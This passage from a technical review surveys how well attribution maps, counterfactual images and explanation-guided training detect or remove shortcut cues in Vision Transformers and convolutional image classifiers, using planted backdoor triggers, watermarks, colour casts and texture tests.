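For each pair of classes, the researchers added 600 altered images to ImageNet's training data, about 0.05% of the total. In the version they used for the maps, these images don't show the trigger and look like ordinary pictures of the target class, but the attacker has adjusted them so that the model represents them like pictures of another class with the trigger. The researchers then trained only the model's last linear layer. Pasting the 30 × 30 pixel trigger onto new images changed the prediction to the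 target class in 61.4% of cases for ViT-Base and 34.8% for ResNet-50.

For the Transformers, they used gradient rollout, a version of attention rollout that includes gradients. In the published examples, it highlighted the trigger on ViT-Base, whereas Grad-CAM missed it on ResNet-50. To test the maps on more images, they covered the brightest small region and ran the model again:

| Model | Type | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on ordinary images |
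|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Vision Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT | Vision Transformer | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% → 74.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |

On ViT-Base, covering the region prevented about 73% of the successful attacks. A randomly placed block of 30 × 30 pixels would rarely hit the trigger, because it covers less than 2% of the image, so this result is good evidence that the map usually found the trigger. On the convolutional networks, the attacks mostly still worked and accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points, so the block placed using Grad-CAM was probably covering the object instead.

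Subramanya and colleagues attribute this difference to the architecture, but they also used a different explanation method for each type of model. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and other methods might have located the trigger for ResNet-50. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues found that gradient-based methods generally located triggers on ResNet-18 better than Grad-CAM and a related method did. Testing several methods on both architectures would show whether the difference comes from the architecture or the explanation method.

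The experiment also has no test for false alarms. The researchers could have shown images with the trigger to the original ViT-Base, which does not associate the trigger with the target class. A vivid square might produce a bright spot for that model too.

The attack changed only the last linear layer, so the original and attacked models have exactly the same attention weights on any image. Their attention maps and ordinary rollout maps are therefore identical, including over the trigger, even though only the attacked model has the shortcut. Gradient rollout is the only one of these methods that can produce different maps for the two models, because it also uses gradients.

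Yang and colleagues offer a better way to score trigger maps. Instead of covering the highlighted pixels, they replace them with the same pixels from the clean image, which avoids introducing black squares. They then measure how much of the trigger's effect remains:

$$\Delta = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(x+c) - f_t(x)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the score of the target class, $x$ the clean image, $x+c$ the image with the trigger, and $\hat{x}$ the partly restored image. If the score is 2 for the clean image, 12 with the trigger and 4 after restoring the highlighted pixels, then $\Delta$ is 0.2, and the highlighted pixels account for 80% of the trigger's effect. Another measure is the share of trigger pixels that the map highlights.

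One study of nine attribution methods found that more visible triggers were not easier to locate. This suggests that a method able to find a bold watermark will not necessarily do worse on a faint one. Results also depended on set-up choices, such as whether the researchers took absolute values and whether they explained the raw score or the probability. The main comparison used only ResNet-18 models with a backdoor, so it measures misses but not false alarms. The same scoring would work on a Vision Transformer.

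### Shortcuts of different strengths

Comparing a model that relies on a cue with one that ignores it leaves out models that rely on it partly. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a shortcut in steps and tested whether a score based on attribution maps changed with it. They call the method OSCAR.

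OSCAR uses three models. The first is the model under test. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected cue does not predict the label. The third learns to recognise the cue itself, for example a patient's sex. For each model, OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all images. It then measures whether the tested model and the cue model favour the same regions beyond what the balanced model would explain. This partial correlation can be written as

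$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

where $T$ is the tested model, $S$ the cue model and $B$ the balanced model. Suppose the tested model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the cue model's and 0.3 with the balanced model's, and the last two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The result is 0.79, which suggests a shortcut. If the three correlations are instead 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the result is only 0.13, because the balanced model accounts for nearly all the agreement.

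The main experiments used convolutional networks. In one, the networks had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the researchers linked hair colour to gender. In another, they had to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the cue. In the strongest version, each of the two groups that broke the link had only 25 of the 10,000 training images. For ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 on CelebA and 0.91 on CheXpert with a 16 × 16 grid. As the researchers increased the exceptions to 40% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, becoming negative on CelebA and approaching zero on CheXpert.

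They repeated the experiment on a Vision Transformer with AttnLRP and found similar patterns. This is the best evidence so far that attribution maps can track the strength of a planted correlation in a Vision Transformer. A linear probe was much less informative, because in the ResNet-50 models for CelebA it recognised gender almost as well when the training data were balanced (AUC 0.972) as when the correlation was strongest (0.982).

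OSCAR still requires someone to name the suspected cue, label images for it and train two extra models. It also assumes the images are roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same thing each time. A high score means two models rely on the same regions, but they may use different features there. Because the signs of a patient's sex have no single known location in an X-ray, the experiment cannot test whether the map highlights the right pixels.

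*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design with a visible mark. It adds a solid block, in a different colour for each class, to a share of the training images that ranges from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. It then tests whether the attribution given to real concepts falls as the classifier comes to rely on the block. Such a fall would show that the classifier relies less on core features, which could alert a user even if the method has no label for the block.

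Natural shortcuts may also appear in only a few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by dividing images into segments and collecting each segment's average attribution in a table, so a person can look for unusual segments there instead of opening every saliency map. On a synthetic dataset derived from ImageNet, this method revealed planted shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of the images.

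### What remains untested on Vision Transformers

The main tests cover different parts of the problem:

| Test | Vision Transformer included | Model that ignores the cue | Misses measured | False alarms measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No, in the main comparison | No | Yes | No |
| Hesse and colleagues | Yes | No | For bird parts | For unimportant parts and objects |
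| Subramanya and colleagues | Yes | No | Indirectly, by covering the trigger | No |
| Achara and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through balanced training | No known location | No known location |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Yes | No | On images with the mark | On images without the mark |

Kuhn and colleagues counted false alarms only on images without the mark, so their test does not show what the method would do if the mark were present but the classifier ignored it.

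Other experiments with Vision Transformers plant cues but don't score a detection method. Suhail and Sethi measured reliance on their white squares and reconstructed typical inputs from the trained models. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) measured a small Vision Transformer's reliance on planted textures. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used planted patches, backgrounds and colours to evaluate training methods that guide a model's explanations.

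There appears to be no published test that plants a visible mark in a Vision Transformer's training data, includes a matched model that does not use the mark, and measures both misses and false alarms. This is true for attention maps, AttnLRP, token removal, the division of a prediction among heads, and sparse autoencoder features. False-alarm rates on Vision Transformers may therefore be higher or lower than those Adebayo and colleagues found on convolutional networks.

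Such a test would not be very difficult to run. A researcher could fine-tune all the layers of two copies of ViT-B/16, one on images whose tags predict the class and one on images with random tags, and run every tool on both. Test images with two tags would check for redundancy, and images with none would show whether any tool gives a warning before the user has seen the cue.

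## Shortcuts with no fixed place: colour, blur and texture

Most of the planted cues so far were marks with a position, such as a tag or a coloured block, so an attribution map could at least highlight them. A colour cast, blur or texture has no fixed position to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps for convolutional networks did poorly when the cue was a blurred background. Vision Transformers have the same problem because the maps still only show where the evidence is in an image.

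### Two models with the same map

An attribution map gives each patch one number. A patch token in ViT-B/16 has 768 entries, which can represent outline, texture and colour separately. If $R_{j,c}$ is the relevance of entry $c$ in patch $j$, the map shows only the total:

$$M_j = \sum_{c=1}^{768} R_{j,c}$$

Summing a patch's contributions into one number shows how much the patch added to the score, but not which of its properties were responsible. Suppose that each patch of a cat photograph has one value for how cat-like its outline is and another for how cat-like its fur is. Both values are 3 for the ear, 2 for the flank and 0 for the wall behind the cat. If one model adds up the outline values and another adds up the fur values, both give the cat a score of 5 and both produce a map of 3, 2 and 0. If someone replaces the fur with elephant skin and the fur values drop to zero, the first model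 still gives a score of 5, but the second gives 0.

A colour cast is even harder to see on a map, because its influence is spread thinly across the whole image. Suppose a yellow tint adds 0.02 to a class score at each of 196 patches, and the object adds another 0.10 at each of its 30 patches. The map is six times brighter on the object than elsewhere, but the tint contributes 3.92 to the score and the object only 3.00. Removing one patch at a time does not reveal the tint, because it remains on the other 195.

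Real photographs carry such cues in forms that people cannot see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders, both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. They covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a frame about three pixels wide on a 224 × 224-pixel image. From this frame, a linear probe on any of the CLIP-type models identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and for some models more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

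They also photographed 730 scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder to find the matching photograph in a collection. Some encoders with almost perfect results fell below 85% when all the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. The camera's trace therefore affected how similar the images were in the encoder's representation, although a classification layer trained on that representation could still avoid relying on it.

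A detector for AI-generated photographs relied heavily on differences between file formats, a cue with no fixed place in the image. For *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) collected 169,751 real photographs from product reviews, all in WebP format, and 16,776 synthetic ones in JPEG. Their detector combined a frozen Vision Transformer with 44 hand-designed pixel statistics. It scored 0.9999 on a measure where random guessing would give about 0.09. When they converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same test, so the conversion had not simply destroyed the evidence that the images were synthetic.

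The researchers first tried to fix the shortcut by converting only the synthetic training images to WebP. The retrained detector then gave synthetic files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being synthetic, because it had learned to recognise this conversion. Giving both classes the same final conversion raised the score on original files by 0.176 on average. Without the hand-designed statistics, the score still rose from 0.716 to 0.857, which suggests that the Vision Transformer's features also contained the compression trace.

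### Shape against texture

The standard test for texture is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and others introduced for convolutional networks in a paper published in 2019. It uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. An algorithm called style transfer makes them by matching a network's internal responses to two source pictures. For the texture, it matches a table of numbers called the Gram matrix:

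$$G_{cd} = \sum_p F_{c,p}\,F_{d,p}$$

Here $F_{c,p}$ is the activity of channel $c$ at position $p$. The sum runs over every position, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

The full set has 1,280 images from 16 broad classes. If a model names the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

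*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 typically classifies images by texture rather than shape in 70–80% of trials, a shape bias of 0.2 to 0.3. Studies have found less texture bias in Vision Transformers, and some researchers attributed the difference to attention across the whole image.

Recent work has weakened both conclusions. The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 0.8 as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also show that the score depends heavily on which answers are permitted. Convolutional networks recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when any ImageNet class was permitted, but 20% and 30% when only the test's own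 classes were. These averages give a shape bias of 0.16 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

The images have flaws too. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams* masked the background texture, and shape bias rose although the shapes and the models were the same. People also have difficulty with the textures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, participants in the study by Kim and colleagues reached 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

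### Current results for Vision Transformers

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one property at a time from ordinary photographs instead of setting two against each other. They cut each image into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed its surfaces to reduce texture, or converted it to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each model achieved on the unaltered images:

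| Model | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional), modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
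| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

The Vision Transformers lost 5–9% of their accuracy on smooth images and 2–6% on grey ones. On the smaller tiles, better training more than doubled the ResNet-50's result and brought it close to the ordinary ViT's. Architecture therefore explains less of the difference than the early studies suggested.

These figures probably understate the use of texture. The researchers' measurements show that smoothing left about half of the texture in place. A model may also switch to shape when texture disappears, just as it can use one watermark when someone removes the other. An average can also hide a shortcut in one class. With 16 classes of equal size, the ViT's 2.3% loss in greyscale could come from a single class that lost more than a third of its correct answers.

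Kim and colleagues built a different replacement, with 6,000 images of 20 classes. Ten classes are easy to recognise by shape and ten by texture, and each test image keeps only the one property. Their score gives a model partial credit for near misses. If $r_i$ is the correct class's position in the model's ranking for image $i$, sensitivity to shape or texture is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

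Correct classes in first, second and fourth place would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

The researchers tested three OpenCLIP and three DINOv2 Vision Transformers, each with a linear classifier on top. All six had a statistically significant preference for shape, whereas only one of the three OpenCLIP models did on the older cue-conflict images. Swin was also more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT, a difference that did not show up in the older test.

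No image in the new test contains both properties, so the test measures which properties a model can use, not which one determines its answer on an ordinary photograph. The shape and texture classes also differ, and some of the preference could arise because one set of classes is easier to recognise.

Neither kind of score identifies a shortcut by itself. Texture is a core feature of a honeycomb or a brain coral. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 models for medical images often depended heavily on colour. Colour can be valid evidence in a stained tissue sample, but it would be a shortcut if it came from one hospital's staining process.

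### Tools that can show a property

The simplest way to test a suspected property is to change it over the whole image and leave everything else alone, as Kuturin and colleagues did with the file format. A researcher who has no suspect can use a **counterfactual image**, an edited copy that changes the model's answer with as small a change as possible. One common way to write the search is

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(z), k\big)$$

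where $d$ measures the size of the edit, $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the edited image $z$ to the new class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A generative model usually keeps the result realistic. If the search turns "cat" into "elephant" by wrinkling the skin and leaves the outline alone, it has separated two properties that share the same patches.

In an example from Delzer and Bender, a classifier has to tell smiling faces from others. One counterfactual changes the mouth, while another leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque, which suggests a shortcut. A heatmap could show that the watermark matters, but not that its opacity does.

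A counterfactual can still miss a cue. The search may stop after finding the mouth, or the generative model may be unable to produce the relevant change, such as a compression trace. A counterfactual may also change two properties at once. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that existing methods focus too narrowly on realistic images and small edits, and neglect fidelity and how easily people can understand the result.

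Head labels and concept features can also describe a property such as colour. Gandelsman and colleagues found CLIP heads whose descriptions are about colours or shapes, and a sparse autoencoder could have a feature for a yellow tint that is active on every patch. Such a label shows that the model encodes the tint. To measure how much the model relies on it, a researcher could run each image with and without the tint and compare the head's contribution to the class score, as in the background swap described earlier.

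### Training a model to give the right map

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 study by David Dembinsky, Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel, tested whether training a model until its map looks right can remove a shortcut that the map reveals. The study used planted cues, including one that covers the whole image.

They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles. The task was to name the clothing, which appeared at random positions, sizes and angles. Each of the ten classes had its own cue:

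- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper left corner.
- **Background:** a particular CIFAR-10 class behind the clothing.
- **Colour cast:** a tint over the whole image.

The cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same match rate as the training images, and another had a rate of 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet.

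To each model's ordinary training loss they added one of four terms, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. In the table, $\xi$ is the model's gradient map, scaled to sum to one, and $E$ is the outline of the clothing, with 1 inside and 0 outside:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains the model on the clothing alone, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Covers the clothing and trains the model to give every class the same probability |
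| Invariance | Penalises the part of the map outside the clothing, $\lVert \xi \odot (1 - E) \rVert_1$ |
| Alignment | Matches the map to the outline, $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$ |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images that the model learns from. Invariance and Alignment change only the map that it has to produce.

To measure reliance directly, the researchers tested each model on pictures with only the clothing and pictures with only the cue. Foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

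$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing only}} - A_{\text{cue only}}$$

A model with 40% accuracy on the clothing and 90% on the coloured square has a preference of −50 points. If training changes these figures to 75% and 30%, the preference becomes +45. Both accuracies need to be reported with the preference, because it could also rise if the model became worse at everything.

On average, Invariance and Alignment raised the share of the map inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images, mainly with Sufficiency, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the images with random cues.

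The study does not attribute these three averages to a single architecture. Its charts show results for ResNet18, and the numbers for ViT-B/16 are on a companion website. The paper's text describes the same overall pattern for ViT-B/16 in accuracy, foreground preference and maps. ViT-B/16 started out stronger, so it had less room to improve.

In the ResNet18, Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and strongly correlated backgrounds, and was weaker and less consistent against the colour cast. Foreground preference rose in the cases where Sufficiency worked best. Isolating the clothing removes the square and the background but leaves the tint on the clothing. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues make the same point about correction methods in general, noting that people can mark a shortcut in an image only if it occupies a particular area.

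### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The gap between 14 points and 1.6 reflects the difference between plausibility and fidelity. A map is plausible if it highlights what a person thinks the model should use, and faithful if it highlights what the model does use. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, a map that highlights the tag is implausible but faithful, and a person looking for shortcuts needs that map. Training the model to produce maps with a brighter lung may remove the tag from the map without stopping the model from relying on it.

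A small calculation shows how this can happen with a gradient map. Let $t$ be 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that the tag contributes

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10t}}$$

to the class score. With the tag present, the contribution is almost exactly 1 and the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is only 0.0005. The tag is dark on the map. If someone erases it, the contribution still falls from 1 to 0.5. Training that penalises the gradient on the tag can push a model towards such a flat region without reducing its reliance.

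The ResNet18 results fit this concern. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with plain gradient maps, then checked the models with six methods. The maps improved most clearly for the three methods that use gradients (plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients). The improvement was weaker and less consistent for the three that hide parts of the image (occlusion, LIME and SHAP). A real shift towards the clothing should have appeared in both groups.

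They also measured fidelity itself. Like the removal test of Achtibat and colleagues, their score compares removing the most relevant parts first with removing the least relevant parts first. It does so in $n$ steps, with a weight $w_i$ that makes the early steps count most:

$$\text{fidelity score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^{3}$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged at step $i$ when the most relevant parts are removed first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is defined the same way, but with the least relevant parts removed first. With four steps, a map scores 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55 if removing its top region immediately changes the prediction, and removing the other regions first leaves the prediction unchanged until the last step.

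Fidelity did not always improve when the other scores did. In the ResNet18 with the strongest background cue, Sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six methods. In ViT-B/16, guidance raised fidelity more often, partly because fidelity started lower, but no training term was consistently best.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in some cases the maps shifted further towards the clothing than the model did. Another possible explanation is the way the score works. A model that relies on a small square changes its answer as soon as the square is removed, which produces a high score. A model that uses the whole garment can still answer correctly when a sleeve is removed, so its score could be lower even if its map is just as accurate. This makes scores hard to compare between models with different strategies.

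### A study that reports success

Other researchers report much larger gains from guiding Vision Transformers with maps. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, extended the relevance-based fine-tuning of Chefer and colleagues. A language model listed visible parts for each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation model found them in 1,500 training images. Fine-tuning then rewarded AttnLRP relevance on these parts, penalised it elsewhere, and kept the model close to its original predictions. The accuracies for ViT-B, with individual terms left out, were:

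| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 35.5% |
| All three terms | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Without the penalty elsewhere | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| Without the reward on parts | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Without the original predictions | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 34.8% |

The eight-point gain on ImageNet-A is far larger than the 1.6 points in the clothing experiment, and most of it depends on the penalty for relevance outside the parts. This supports the view that the model now uses backgrounds less. On ObjectNet, however, either map term alone produced almost the whole gain. The table doesn't include a version trained with neither map term, so some of the improvement could come from further training on the model's own confident predictions.

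Elisha and colleagues attribute part of their success to marking specific parts instead of whole objects. When they compared the two directly on ImageNet-A, ViT-B's accuracy was 26.1% with parts and 24.1% with whole objects. But the finished method's accuracy on that test set varies from 24.1% to 27.8% across the paper's tables, which is more than the 2-point difference between parts and whole objects.

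The two studies can both be right. Elisha and colleagues used a different map, AttnLRP, and tested on natural photographs, where many features change together. They planted no shortcut and did not measure accuracy on the cue alone, so their gains show better performance on difficult images but are only indirect evidence about reliance on shortcuts.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also report success on natural and medical images in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*. Their model selects the most informative patches using predictions of where people would look, instead of recordings of radiologists' eye movements. This changes the evidence that reaches the model, much as Sufficiency does, although a second path still lets it attend to every patch.

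All these forms of guidance mark an area of the image, so the model can still use a tint or texture inside that area. Varying the property itself during training is more promising. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with stronger random alterations to its images, the model encoded less information about cameras and image processing. For a colour cast, the equivalent would be to tint the training images at random, with the same mix of tints in every class, and then measure whether changing the tint still changes the prediction.
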